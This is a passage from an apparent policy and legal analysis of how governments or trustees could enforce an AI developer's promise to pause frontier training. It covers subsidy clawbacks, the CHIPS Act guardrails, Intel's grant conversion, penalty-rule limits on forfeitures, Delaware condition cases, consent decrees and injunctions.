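A government can also back a pause covenant by giving the developer something valuable and keeping the right to take it back. If it gives money, the duty to repay is called a clawback. A bond or escrow puts the developer's own money at risk and has someone else hold or guarantee it, whereas a clawback leaves the government's money with the developer, who may have spent it on buildings or chips by the time it breaks the covenant. Unless the government has taken security, it then has to collect an ordinary debt, as regulators did with self-bonded coal companies.

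Developers will find a clawback easier to accept than a bond because it ties up none of their capital. But if a developer that breaks its promise has to repay only the original sum, the grant becomes an interest-free loan. A developer that received $1 billion and earned 10 percent a year on it would have about $2.1 billion after eight years. If it then broke its promise and repaid the $1 billion, it would keep about $1.1 billion. A clawback should therefore include interest from the day the government pays the grant.

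### The CHIPS Act guardrails

Most subsidies require a company to do something, such as hire people. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which provided about $52 billion to support American chip making, also bars companies that take its grants from expanding chip production in certain countries. This makes the Act's restrictions, known as guardrails, the closest existing model for a pause tied to public money.

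The Department of Commerce, through its agency NIST, published the detailed rules in September 2023 as part 231 of title 15 of the federal regulations. For ten years after the award, the company and its corporate group may not materially expand chip-making capacity in a "country of concern", such as China, Iran, North Korea or Russia. According to NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions*, any new factory counts as an expansion, and so does raising an existing factory's capacity by more than 5 percent over the ten years. The limits are looser for older "legacy" chips, and a company may build a new factory for them if at least 85 percent of the factory's output goes into products used in a country of concern.

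A separate restriction bars the company, during the term of the award, from knowingly doing joint research with a "foreign entity of concern", or licensing technology to one, if the technology raises national security concerns. The law firm Crowell & Moring calls this standard "amorphous". Commerce can also write terms into each contract that let it recover up to the full award if a related company does the forbidden research. These terms are meant to stop a parent company from letting a subsidiary take the grant and then doing the research itself.

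The procedure for a forbidden expansion is as follows:

1. The company notifies Commerce of any planned deal that may expand capacity in a country of concern, even if it believes an exception applies. Its chief executive or an equivalent officer certifies the notice. Commerce can also open a review itself, using information from anyone.
2. Commerce has 90 days to reach an initial decision. The company then has 14 days to ask for reconsideration, and Commerce has 60 days to answer.
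3. If the final decision goes against the company, it must stop the deal, and its chief executive must certify within 45 days that it has done so. A false certificate can be a crime.
4. A company that carries on, or that has already made a forbidden deal, owes the government the full award. Commerce may waive some or all of the debt if the company signs and keeps an agreement that reduces the risk to national security.

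Commerce has no such discretion over a breach of the main technology restriction. The Act requires it to recover the full award.

The duty to report doubtful cases and the chief executive's certificate would both be useful in a pause covenant, but the timetable would be too slow. The steps can take 209 days, not counting time Commerce spends waiting for information. That may be acceptable for a factory that takes years to build, but a developer could finish a six-month training run before it had to stop. Interest also runs only from the final decision, so a company that breaks its promise late has had years of interest-free use of the money.

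The Department of Commerce's original definition of expansion referred only to "an existing facility", which seemed to allow entirely new factories. The department corrected this mistake three months later. Anyone defining a covered run could make a similar one.

Companies have been willing to sign agreements with these guardrails, including Samsung and SK Hynix, which both have large factories in China. But the guardrails do not stop companies from selling chips in China, which accounts for about a third of all chip sales according to SIA (2023), the American chip industry's trade association. Export controls also already restricted advanced production there. The companies were therefore probably giving up much less than a frontier developer would by pausing.

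### Recapture of the tax credit

Chip makers can also claim a federal tax credit, now worth 35 percent of what they invest in an American chip factory, if construction begins by the end of 2026. The credit carries a similar ban on expansion, but no technology restriction. A company that breaks the ban within ten years of starting to use the factory must repay the entire credit, which tax lawyers call recapture, unless it abandons the expansion within 45 days of a notice from the Treasury.

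The ordinary recapture rule for investment credits applies when a company sells the asset early or stops using it for the business. The amount recaptured falls by a fifth of the credit each year, reaching zero after five years. Under the chip rule, it stays at 100 percent of the credit for the whole decade. A company with a $10 billion factory therefore still has $3.5 billion at risk in the ninth year, when the ordinary rule would put nothing at risk. The chip rule is the better model for a pause covenant because the full sum should stay at risk throughout, as with a bond.

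As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have recovered any award or credit for a breach of these bans. It is too early to conclude much from this, because Commerce signed most of the large awards in late 2024 and their ten-year bans run until late 2034. Commerce also has nothing to recover from a company that keeps its promise.

### How Intel's grant became a government shareholding

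The terms of Intel's award changed within a year, although nobody had accused the company of breaking the guardrails. In November 2024 the Commerce Department agreed to pay Intel up to $7.865 billion as it reached milestones in building and equipping factories. By August 2025 Intel had received about $2.2 billion. The new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wanted shares in return for the rest. "We should get an equity stake for our money," he said, as quoted by Fortune (2025).

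Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 22 August, a notice to investors, sets out the terms. The government would release the remaining $5.7 billion and pay another $3.2 billion under Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for national security. In return, Intel would issue 433.3 million shares, about 10 percent of the company.

*‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) describes court documents about how the deal came about. A Commerce lawyer told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The lawyer accepted that the board could refuse but said he could not predict the consequences. A shareholder is suing over what he calls extortion. Intel replies that its board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December.

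The original conditions fared very differently, as the amended contract attached to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 27 August makes clear:

| Condition in the 2024 award | After the conversion |
|---|---|
| Reach project milestones before each payment | Removed |
| Share cash flow above a threshold with the government | Removed |
| Meet workforce policies | Removed, except where the law requires them |
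| File regular reports under the contract | Removed |
| Spend the award only on permitted uses | Kept |
| Do not expand in countries of concern | Kept, with possible repayment |
| Do not share sensitive technology with certain foreign entities | Kept, with possible repayment |

The contract also kept a clawback for failing to complete the projects, but it redefined completion as spending an amount equal to the award. When Intel signed, it certified that it had already spent that much, so it had apparently already met the condition. The parties to a pause covenant could make it ineffective in the same way, by keeping the penalty but changing the definition of a covered run.

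Intel no longer has to reach the milestones, but it is still bound by the guardrails, probably because Congress wrote them into the Act, while Commerce could negotiate most of the other terms. Commerce agreed to release Intel only "to the maximum extent permissible under applicable law". A pause condition should therefore be in the statute that creates the subsidy, so that an agency could not negotiate it away, although a later Congress could still repeal it.

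One of the new terms is a useful precedent for an equity stake. The government received a five-year warrant to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each, which it can use only if Intel stops owning at least 51 percent of its foundry business, the part that makes chips for other companies. According to the Los Angeles Times opinion column *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026), Intel's shares closed at $62.54 on 1 December. At that price, selling control of the foundry would let the government buy shares for about $10.2 billion less than their market value, ignoring dilution. At the June peak of $142.35, the discount would have been $29.4 billion. Intel's owners already stand to lose billions if the company does something it has agreed to avoid, though the amount changes greatly with the share price.

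The government's shareholding in Intel is a worse model. It was worth $27.1 billion on 1 December, so every 10 percent fall in Intel's share price costs the government $2.7 billion. A government that held 10 percent of a frontier developer would have the same conflict of interest as OpenAI's nonprofit.

Commerce has continued to take shares and revise awards. In July 2026 it signed letters of intent to give seven companies $874 million and take a minority stake in each, according to CNA's *US signs letters of intent worth $874 million to boost semiconductor research*. In October it amended an award to the chip maker GlobalFoundries, redirecting up to $955 million towards newer technologies at its plants in New York and Vermont. ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Shifts $955M in GlobalFoundries CHIPS Award* adds that Commerce will take about 4 percent of the company under a separate agreement. GlobalFoundries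 also agreed to raise its investment in those plants to $5 billion, so this renegotiation increased at least one of the company's commitments.

### Foxconn and the record of state clawbacks

American states have much longer experience with conditional subsidies. In 2017 Wisconsin offered the electronics manufacturer Foxconn up to $2.85 billion in tax credits to invest $10 billion in a display factory and create 13,000 jobs. The state would pay only after Foxconn had hired and invested. At the end of 2019, Foxconn had 281 eligible employees but needed at least 520 to qualify for that year, so Wisconsin refused to pay. In 2021 the state and the company replaced the contract with one worth up to $80 million, for 1,454 jobs and an investment of $672 million.

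Paying afterwards protected the state far better than a clawback would have, because the state had no money to recover. Local governments were more exposed because they had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on land, roads and water pipes. Their contract gave them some protection by requiring Foxconn to pay property tax from 2023 on a site value of at least $1.4 billion, regardless of what it had built. Microsoft has since bought much of the land for data centres.

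Ohio had already given General Motors more than $60 million in tax credits in return for a promise to keep its Lordstown car plant open, but the company closed the plant years earlier than it had promised. In 2020 the state enforced its contract by making the company repay $28 million, less than half of the credits, and spend another $12 million on local projects.

Nobody has a reliable national figure for how often states use clawbacks. The research group Good Jobs First surveyed 238 state subsidy programmes in 2012. Most required companies to report their results and had some penalty for failure. But many agencies did not check the reports independently or had discretion over whether to impose the penalty, and few published what they had recovered. A state that reports few clawbacks may have reliable companies, easy targets or officials who quietly lower them, and it is rarely possible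 to tell which from the published data.

To enforce a pause, the government could pay a subsidy in yearly instalments, each after an evaluator confirms that the developer has kept the covenant. The government could then withhold money instead of having to recover it, but the developer would have less to lose each year. If the government pays $1 billion in five equal instalments, a developer that breaks the pause in the fifth year loses only $200 million. The contract therefore also needs a clawback of the earlier payments.

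### What a government could offer an AI developer

Governments could attach a pause condition to support other than cash grants. They can supply or subsidise the electricity, land, chips and credit that a frontier developer needs in enormous quantities. The sums below are illustrative, except for Intel's award and the military contracts.

| Benefit | Illustration | What the government could do on breach | Main difficulty |
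|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | $7.9 billion, the size of Intel's direct award | Demand repayment | The developer may have spent it |
| Sales tax exemption | $3 billion, from a 6 percent tax on $50 billion of equipment | Collect the unpaid tax | Another state may offer the exemption with no conditions |
| Loan guarantee | $1 billion a year, from cutting interest on $50 billion by two points | Charge the developer a large fee | Lenders won't rely on a guarantee that a breach can cancel |
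| Public computing capacity | Machine time worth $2 billion | Suspend access | The developer can use its own machines |
| Procurement | Up to $200 million, the ceiling of the military contracts given to four developers in 2025 | Stop buying | Agencies may depend on the model |
| Land and power | A grid connection a year early | Suspend the lease or supply | Other users may depend on the same site |

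Tax exemptions are the most practical starting point because most states already offer them to data centres. Virginia gave up $928 million through its exemption in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the state legislature's audit commission. Developers also replace their chips every few years, so the exemption keeps its value long after construction ends. But a state acting alone might lose the next data centre to a neighbour, so a federal condition would work much better.

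If the government can cut off the developer's electricity, it can stop a forbidden run even if the developer wants to continue, whereas a financial penalty works only if it persuades the developer to stop. The developer would reasonably object that its paying customers use the same data centre. To protect them, the contract could require the developer to train only on separately metered machines and allow the government to cut power only to those. Even then, the developer might move the run to another site.

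Public money is small compared with what developers spend privately. Anthropic's spending commitments of $895.4 billion are about 17 times the whole CHIPS Act fund. Matching Developer A's $22 billion stake would use 42 percent of that fund. None of the cash sums in the table comes close to that stake, but a developer short of electricity might value an early grid connection at far more than any of them.

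### Would a developer refuse the money?

A developer that cares only about profit has little reason to refuse a grant if the only penalty for breaking the pause is repayment. Suppose developer A receives $5 billion and later gets a trigger report. If it breaks the pause, at worst it returns the $5 billion with interest, which leaves it roughly where it would have been without the grant. If breaking the pause gains it $20 billion, it will take the grant now and break the promise later. A clawback of this size is easy to get signed because it does so little to deter developers from breaking the pause.

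The subsidy can do more if it pays the developer to sign a covenant to pause and a separate stake secures that covenant. Assume A expects a 30 percent chance of one trigger report in five years and expects a pause to cost it $20 billion. The expected cost of pausing is then $6 billion. Keeping $22 billion in escrow costs another $6.6 billion over the five years, at the rates assumed earlier. A should sign if the subsidy is worth more than about $12.6 billion. That is 1.6 times Intel's direct award, and five such subsidies would cost $63 billion, more than the whole CHIPS Act fund. The price per developer would fall if all five had to pause together, and a common condition set by the government would probably carry less antitrust risk than an agreement among the developers.

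A has better reasons to refuse than the losses from a pause. Evaluators would see its secrets, and it would depend on a government that can change its mind. Intel warned its investors that the Commerce Department could unilaterally amend its agreement with the company to comply with new federal law, and that enforcing a contract against a government is "inherently uncertain".

A government can also use its buying power to discourage restraint. In February 2026 the Pentagon moved to designate Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company pressed for limits on military use of its models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Howard Lutnick, Intel CEO Sued Over Firm’s Sale of 10% to US*. A developer that relied on public power or loans would be more exposed to such pressure. The covenant should therefore bar the government from withdrawing the benefit because the developer has paused or refused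 to lift a safeguard the covenant requires.

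## Drafting a forfeiture that survives the penalty rule

B can size the stake correctly, hold it in escrow and increase it as Developer A grows, and still lose it in court under the penalty rule. Courts applying the rule compare an agreed sum with the loss or interest it protects. The $200 billion stake is A's expected gain of $100 billion, doubled because B might not be able to collect, and is unrelated to B's loss. American judges have traditionally seen a sum meant to frighten someone into performing as a sign of a penalty, so A's lawyers would use that calculation as evidence.

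If a challenge under the penalty rule succeeds, the judge will usually strike out the whole clause rather than reduce the sum to a reasonable one. B could then claim only ordinary damages.

### What ordinary damages would give B

Ordinary damages cover only the loss that B can prove with reasonable certainty and that both sides could have foreseen when they signed. B generally can't recover more for a deliberate breach.

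Suppose A trains a model for six months during a pause and nothing goes wrong. If B is a trustee, it has lost no money. If a disaster follows three years later, B must show that the forbidden run caused it, rather than A's later training or another company's model.

B could argue that the loss is the added risk. If the breach raised the chance of a $16 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points, the expected harm would rise by $16 billion. But courts normally award damages only for losses that have happened, and B would bear very little of that $16 billion.

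Courts can instead take away the gain from a breach. In *Kansas v. Nebraska* (2015), Nebraska had used too much water from a shared river. The US Supreme Court ordered it to pay $3.7 million for Kansas's losses and another $1.8 million because it had profited from knowingly risking the breach. This gives B some support for a stake based on A's gain. But such awards are rare, and this one concerned an agreement between states that Congress had approved. Even an award of A's full gain would be $100 billion, half of the stake.

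### Three tests for an agreed sum

| Test | When a court refuses to enforce the sum | Likely result for the $200 billion stake |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement (Second) of Contracts, section 356 | It is unreasonably large given the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving loss | Probably fails if B is a trustee, uncertain if B is a government |
| California Civil Code, section 1671(b) | A proves that it was unreasonable in the circumstances at signing | Uncertain, but A has the burden of proof |
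| English law since 2015 | It is out of all proportion to B's legitimate interest in performance | Best chance of the three |

Section 356 of the Restatement, a summary of American contract law that many courts follow, gives the parties more freedom to estimate a loss that is hard to prove. Few losses are harder to prove than an increased risk of catastrophe. But under the official commentary, a substantial sum is unenforceable if the breach clearly caused no loss. A would point out that no disaster had happened. B's best answer is that the covenant protected the public from a risk, so the loss occurred when A took the risk. To justify $200 billion, B would need a credible estimate that the breach would raise the chance of a $16 trillion disaster by 1.25 percentage points. For a $22 billion stake, 0.14 points would be enough.

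The same section limits a bond to the actual loss, so B gains nothing by calling the stake a bond. Delaware's courts apply a similar test for liquidated damages. In *Brazen v. Bell Atlantic* (1997), the state's Supreme Court upheld a $550 million fee for abandoning a merger, about 2 percent of Bell Atlantic's market value. A $22 billion stake is also about 2 percent of A's value, but a $200 billion stake is 20 percent. The merger fee also had a clearer commercial basis than either stake, since it reflected the cost of losing the deal.

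California's test is slightly more favorable to B. A judge looks only at what the parties knew when they signed, so it does not matter if a forbidden run turns out to be harmless. But the state's Supreme Court held in *Ridgley v. Topa Thrift & Loan* (1998) that the sum must bear a reasonable relationship to the range of harm the parties could have anticipated. B should therefore have a written estimate of that harm before anyone signs.

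The UK Supreme Court moved furthest from comparing the sum forfeited with the loss suffered in two cases it decided together in 2015. In *ParkingEye v Beavis*, a driver overstayed a free two-hour limit by 56 minutes and refused to pay an £85 charge. The parking company had lost nothing, but the court enforced the charge because the company had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces free for other shoppers, and £85 was not out of all proportion to that interest. In *Cavendish v Makdessi*, the seller of an advertising business broke a promise not to compete and so lost up to about $44 million of the sale price. The court enforced that forfeiture too. It accepted that a clause may be meant to deter, but said that nobody has a legitimate interest in simply punishing the other side.

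A trustee for the public has a much more serious interest than a car park operator. A would reply that doubling the stake to allow for undetected breaches is punishment, and no English court has ruled on that argument for a stake anywhere near this large. The parties could choose English law and keep the escrow in London. But if A fought the case at home in the United States, the judge might refuse to apply English law where it conflicted with a fundamental policy of the state most closely connected to the contract.

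### What the Windfall Clause analysis adds

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, under which AI developers would promise to share extreme profits with the public. A law student later examined what an English court would do if a developer broke that promise, and found the remedies so weak that a rational developer would usually prefer to break it. He shelved the work in 2023 and recommended asking an experienced barrister, but he identified several problems that also affect a pause:

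- **Remoteness.** A claimant can recover only losses that the parties knew at signing were "not unlikely". A judge will estimate the value of a lost chance, but awards nothing if it is no more than "remote speculation".
- **Sceptical judges.** A claim that one company is about to control more than 1 percent of the world economy may sound outlandish until it comes true. The claimant must also prove it from technical records that the developer controls.
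- **Biased or divided experts.** The parties could leave the amount of damages to a panel of experts. But the developer would press for members who doubt that AI will advance quickly, and the panel's estimates could vary wildly.
- **The penalty rule.** The contract could state that both parties regard a windfall as a realistic prospect, which might stop the developer from later calling it speculative. The student thought a court would more likely than not reject this as a penalty, because the developer could then owe billions to someone who might have received nothing if it had kept its promise.

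A pause covenant avoids the remoteness problem because the parties fix the sum in advance. It also makes the experts' job easier, since they decide whether a run exceeded a computing limit instead of forecasting AI profits. But when A challenges the stake, B must still defend its estimate of the danger to a sceptical judge.

A statement of agreed facts would help there, because A would find it awkward to call the danger imaginary after signing a document that describes it. The statement cannot remove the penalty rule, which courts apply as a matter of public policy. The student also points out that English judges presume well-advised parties of similar bargaining power know best what interests they are protecting. He suggests one such interest is preventing a successful breach from encouraging others across the industry. B should include that interest in the statement, particularly if other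 developers have signed similar covenants.

### Making compliance a condition

Drafters can also try to avoid the penalty rule altogether. The rule applies to sums due on breach, so a contract might instead grant a benefit only if a stated condition is met. Delaware's courts have recently been very willing to enforce such terms.

Six partners left the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald and joined competitors. Their partnership agreement spread part of their money over four years, on condition that they did not compete before each payment, and the firm withheld between just under $100,000 and more than $5 million from each of them. The Delaware Court of Chancery found the forfeiture unreasonable in *Ainslie v. Cantor Fitzgerald, L.P.* (2023), but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Cantor Fitzgerald, L.P. v. Ainslie* (2024). It said that liquidated damages are a remedy for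 breach, whereas the partners had failed to meet a condition for payment and had been free to compete if they gave up the money. It held that courts should enforce such a bargain between sophisticated parties unless there is unconscionability, bad faith or some other extraordinary circumstance.

The court also relied on Delaware's partnership statute, which lets partners agree to penalties and forfeitures that an ordinary commercial contract could not contain. A matching statute covers limited liability companies (LLCs).

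Later that year the court extended the rule to a plant manager who earned $109,000 and had joined a competitor soon after resigning. His former employer wanted back the proceeds of eight years of stock awards, worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. Chief Justice Seitz (2024), in *LKQ Corporation v. Robert Rutledge*, confirmed that the rule is not limited to partnerships and can cover shares that the employee has already sold. He left open an exception for a forfeiture so extreme that an unsophisticated person has no real choice. When the case returned to the federal appeals court, Judge Scudder (2025), in *LKQ Corporation v. Robert Rutledge*, read that exception very narrowly. He ruled that the employer could enforce the forfeiture if the manager had broken the agreement, and left that question to a lower court. A developer with a large legal department could hardly claim the exception as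 an unsophisticated party.

To use these cases, A's founders could move their shares into a Delaware LLC and receive units in return. The LLC agreement would transfer 18 percent of the units to an independent safety fund if the named expert certified that a covered run took place during a pause. As with founders' shares in escrow, this would not deter the other shareholders, so larger investors would have to join to put $200 billion at risk. This is probably the strongest private route, because the statute permits penalties.

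The condition should refer to the run, not to a breach of the covenant. Cantor Fitzgerald's agreement imposed a forfeiture on partners who breached certain promises and, separately, on partners who competed. The Court of Chancery held the promises void, so the partners could not have breached them. The Supreme Court upheld the forfeiture under the condition against competing, which didn't depend on those promises. Similarly, if a court found A's promise to pause an unreasonable restraint of trade, A would still have carried out a covered run. But this wording would not save a condition that was itself part of an illegal agreement among rivals.

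### Where the condition might fail

The Delaware cases rest on the idea that a person can reasonably choose to compete and give up the money, as many do. Cantor Fitzgerald appears from its internal documents to have withheld payments from about 40 percent of its former partners. B wants a stake so large that A would never choose to lose it, which makes it much less convincing to say that A has a free choice. The partners were also giving up deferred benefits, whereas cash that A puts in escrow is its own money. A judge could easily decide that a condition on returning that cash is in effect a bond, and apply the Restatement's limit.

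B will want to be able to ask a court to stop the run as well as take the stake, which creates another difficulty. In *Cantor Fitzgerald*, the court noted that the forfeiture in that case could not be enforced by an injunction, a court order to stop doing something. Some of the agreements in *LKQ* did allow injunctions. The federal court had asked whether that mattered, but as Scudder notes, the Delaware court did not answer.

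B has some assurance that A's founders would still have to keep the pause after losing their shares. In *North American Fire v. Doorly*, a company dismissed an employee for allegedly starting a competing business, and the dismissal automatically cancelled even his vested units, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Rules Restrictive Covenants Survive Forfeiture*. He argued that he was no longer bound because the company had taken back the only thing it gave him. *Delaware Supreme Court Holds That Automatic Forfeiture Provision Does Not Invalidate Contract* (Ahmad, Bookout and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court disagreed in February 2026. The test is whether he received something of value when he signed.

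Other recent decisions have been less favourable to forfeitures. In *Thompson Street v. Sonova*, a dispute over money held in escrow after a company sale, the buyer could claim compensation only if it gave proper notice. The Delaware Supreme Court (2025) agreed that this was a condition, but said a judge may excuse failing to meet it if the requirement was not material to the agreement and the forfeiture would be disproportionate. Business Law Today's *A Crack in Delaware's Contractarianism* calls the decision a break with the state's usual deference to contracts.

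The exception should not help a developer that trains during a pause, since pausing is the main purpose of the contract. But it might well help one that loses $200 billion for filing a report a day late, so the covenant should reserve the full forfeiture for covered runs. B also has to follow the notice rules. In *Thompson Street Capital Partners IV LP v Sonova United States Hearing Instruments*, Justice Valihura held that the buyer had to meet the stricter notice rules in the merger agreement as well as those in the escrow agreement.

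A party that causes a condition to fail may also be unable to rely on the failure. Cadwalader's *Delaware Court Refuses to Enforce Earn-Out Condition Allegedly Frustrated by Buyer* (2026) describes a case in which a buyer allegedly delayed a customer's payment past the deadline for the sellers to earn an additional payment. The court let the sellers' claim proceed. If the return of A's money depends on a certificate from the evaluator, B must not delay the evaluator's work and then keep the money.

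This depends on Delaware law applying. *Cantor Fitzgerald* lists California, where several frontier developers are based, among the states that review such forfeitures for reasonableness. Debevoise (2024) notes that Delaware judges have recently chosen to apply other states' laws in noncompete disputes. The parties should therefore choose Delaware law explicitly and use a Delaware entity, though a court elsewhere may still decline to apply it.

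### A price for continuing

The parties could also write the covenant as a choice, so that A must either pause or pay $200 billion for permission to continue. If A continues and pays, it has broken no promise, so the penalty rule should not apply. English courts do not review the fairness of a price. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Blank v. Borden* (1974), where a homeowner had to pay an estate agent's commission if she withdrew her property from sale early. She had a genuine choice between leaving the house on the market and paying to withdraw it.

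But courts look at the substance of the clause, and A would never pay $200 billion to avoid a pause if avoiding it is worth $100 billion. A price high enough to guarantee a pause is too high to be a realistic option. A might pay $90 billion, but then the public would get money instead of a pause.

Lowering the price also fails to deter secret training. If A trains without telling B, it breaks its promise to pay the price and owes B that sum. With a price of $90 billion and a 50 percent chance that B collects it, a secret run costs A $45 billion on average and gains it $100 billion. To prevent this, B would have to return to the $200 billion price. A price may suit a short extension that B is content to sell, but it does not suit a pause that protects the public.

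### Releasing the stake in stages

The escrow agent might return the stake in 20 quarterly payments of $10 billion, each after the evaluator certifies that A has kept the pause. This schedule resembles the yearly payments in *Cantor Fitzgerald*, and a judge may find it easier to accept that A loses $10 billion for a quarter in which it breaches than $200 billion for a single day's breach. But as with any early release, the stake shrinks over time, and only $10 billion would be left in the last quarter.

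A better contract would leave the whole stake in escrow and make the loss grow with the breach. Judges are suspicious of a contract that sets the same large sum for trivial and serious breaches. If A forfeited about $1.1 billion for each day of a forbidden run, it would lose $33 billion after 30 days and the full $200 billion after six months. If A's gain builds up steadily, this would deter it nearly as well as a single sum, because 30 days of training would bring it only about $16 billion. If most of the gain comes from the final week of a run, or from one early discovery, the daily amount would have to vary to match.

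A court can undo a forfeiture even if the money was put up in advance. In *Workers Trust v Dojap* (1993), the Privy Council, the final court of appeal for Jamaica, made a bank return a buyer's 25 percent deposit on land because the customary deposit was 10 percent. A pause has no customary deposit, so B would have to justify the amount by the danger.

### A bond required by statute

A legislature can override the penalty rule. In *Clark v. Barnard* (1883), a Rhode Island statute required a railroad company to give the state a $100,000 bond that it would complete its line by a set date. The company did not finish in time, and the US Supreme Court let the state keep the whole sum without proving any loss. A statute could similarly require developers to post a pause bond before training very large models, and make the full amount forfeit on breach. Mine reclamation laws usually let the regulator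 keep only what the restoration costs, so they are not a model for this.

In the United States, a statutory forfeiture might violate the constitutional ban on excessive fines. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a traveller had failed to declare $357,144 in cash as he left the country. The Supreme Court held that taking all of it was grossly disproportional to the offence. The Court has never decided whether the ban protects corporations, but A would certainly claim its protection. A forfeiture tied to the danger of the run would be easier to defend than one tied to A's share price.

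Legislators could help without requiring a bond by passing a short statute that has courts enforce an agreed forfeiture in a pause covenant, as Delaware already does for forfeitures in LLC agreements. The CFIUS rules on agreed damages are another precedent. The statute would place no burden on developers that sign no covenant, and it would remove most of the legal doubt for those that do.

### A consent decree

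If a government has already sued A, the two sides can settle through a consent decree, an agreement that a judge approves and can enforce as a court order. Environmental decrees often include stipulated penalties, which are fixed sums for each missed deadline or day of violation. In *United States v. Krilich* (1997), a federal appeals court upheld about $1.3 million in stipulated penalties against a property developer who had missed a deadline for creating a wetland.

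This route is useful for a pause because a judge has approved the terms in advance and the government, which sues on behalf of the public, does not need to have suffered a commercial loss. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could end in such a settlement, with a duty to pause and a daily penalty for ignoring it.

The penalty would have to bear some reasonable relation to the case. A federal decree can go further than the judge could have gone after a trial, provided it resolves a real dispute and serves the purpose of the law behind the claim. But California's claims carry civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, and a judge might hesitate to approve a $200 billion stake as part of a settlement. California courts have also applied the penalty rule to settlements. In *Vitatech v. Sporn* (2017), a company agreed to pay $75,000 to settle a case and, if it failed to pay, to accept a judgment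 that came to more than $300,000. It didn't pay, and an appeals court refused to enforce the larger judgment. It is unclear how far this limits a settlement with the state. Circumstances in AI would also almost certainly change significantly, and A could then ask the judge to relax the decree.

### A revised clause 9

Since any of these routes could fail, B should divide the stake between at least two. The specimen covenant's final clause might then read:

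9. If A carries out a covered run during a pause and does not cure it:
   - (a) A pays $219 million for each day of the run, up to $40 billion, from escrow. The schedule records how the parties estimated the risk to the public.
   - (b) Under a separate LLC agreement, units representing 15 percent of A pass to the safety fund when the named expert certifies the run, whether or not the run is a breach.
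   - (c) B may also ask a court to stop the run.
   - (d) If a court refuses to enforce one paragraph, the others remain in force.

The $40 billion is the expected loss if a six-month breach raises the chance of a $16 trillion disaster by 0.25 percentage points. The units would be worth $165 billion if the breach raised A's value to $1.1 trillion. The two amounts together slightly exceed the $200 billion stake if the run lasts the full six months. If a judge struck out paragraph (b), the remaining $40 billion would deter a breach only if A stood to gain less than $20 billion. Without paragraph (a), the units would still deter a breach for a gain of up to about $81 billion.

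Paragraph (c) carries some risk, because A could argue that the Delaware cases don't apply to a forfeiture when B also has a right to an injunction. B should still keep the paragraph, because no stake will deter leaders who think the next model is worth more than everything they could lose.

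## Getting a court to order the pause

Paragraph (c) of the revised clause 9 lets B ask a court for an injunction to stop a forbidden run. An order to carry out a promise in a contract is called specific performance. Under either order, A can't simply pay B and carry on training.

Judges are more willing to forbid an act than to compel one. In *Lumley v Wagner* (1852), an opera singer had agreed to perform at one London theatre and nowhere else. The judge said he had no means of making her sing there, but he forbade her from singing for a rival. In *Co-operative Insurance v Argyll* (1997), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused to order a supermarket to stay open until its lease ended, because judges might have had to rule repeatedly on whether the company was running it properly.

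A's promise to start no covered runs is easy to enforce because a judge only needs to look at computing records. A promise to build adequate safeguards would be much harder to enforce, so B should make safeguards a condition of resuming training. That way, B never has to ask a judge to order A to build them.

### What B has to prove

US federal courts apply a four-part test from *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case that WIPO, the United Nations' intellectual property agency, reproduces in full. After a jury found that eBay had infringed a patent, the trial judge refused an injunction, but an appeals court held that an injunction should follow infringement almost automatically. The Supreme Court rejected both approaches and told judges to weigh the first four points below in each case. The fifth point is a separate requirement.

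| Point | B's argument | A's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Irreparable injury | Nobody can undo the risk to the public | B has lost nothing |
| Inadequate damages | Nobody can calculate the harm | The parties agreed on a sum |
| Balance of hardships | A only has to keep its promise | A could lose $20 billion and its lead |
| Public interest | The pause protects everyone | The country needs A's models |
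| Certain terms | The covenant sets a computing limit | The parties disagree about which runs count |

A's answer on damages is weaker than it seems, because the Restatement of Contracts says that a court may grant an injunction even if the contract fixes a sum for breach. The *eBay* opinion also recognises that a patent owner who is willing to sell licences may still suffer irreparable injury. But if the covenant let A pay to continue, continuing on those terms would not be a breach that a court could forbid.

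Justice Kennedy added in *eBay* that some companies use the threat of an injunction to extract exorbitant fees. A judge might suspect a rival developer of doing the same, which is another reason to prefer a government or an independent trustee as the enforcing party.

English courts are friendlier to B. In the classic statement, from the House of Lords' 1878 decision in *Doherty v Allman*, Lord Cairns said that if people knowingly promise not to do something, the court should hold them to it without weighing convenience or the amount of harm. The landlord still lost, because the lease only required the tenant to keep the old storehouses in repair and didn't forbid turning them into homes.

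Lord Cairns's remark was therefore not part of the decision, as the judge in *Hampstead and Suburban Properties Ltd v Diomedous* (1969) acknowledged. The judge still relied on it to order a stop, before trial, to music that breached a covenant. In a passage quoted by the legal research company Alexi, he refused to allow the defendant "a holiday from the enforcement of his obligation until the trial".

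The promise must be specific. In *Bower v Bantam Investments* (1972), a man who had sold land tried to stop its piecemeal resale. The court held that he had to identify something the buyer had agreed not to do, and that conduct inconsistent with the buyer's obligations was not enough. A pause covenant should therefore say "A will not start or continue a covered run", not just that A will support a pause.

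English judges can also award damages in place of an injunction. In *Jaggard v Sawyer* (1994), the Court of Appeal refused a homeowner an injunction and left her with under £700 in damages after her neighbours breached a covenant and built a house that they could reach only by crossing her part of a private road. She had not sought an interim order before they built it. B could also be left with only damages if it waited until A had finished training to seek an order.

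Choosing English law does not guarantee the English approach. An American court would probably apply its own test for an injunction, and an English court might have little power to enforce an order against a developer whose staff and computers are in the United States.

### Orders in large commercial disputes

Delaware judges have ordered companies to go through with very large deals. In *IBP v. Tyson* (2001), the poultry company Tyson Foods had agreed to buy the meatpacker IBP for about $3.2 billion, then tried to withdraw. The court found that Tyson had no valid excuse and ordered it to complete the purchase, partly because damages would have been hard to calculate.

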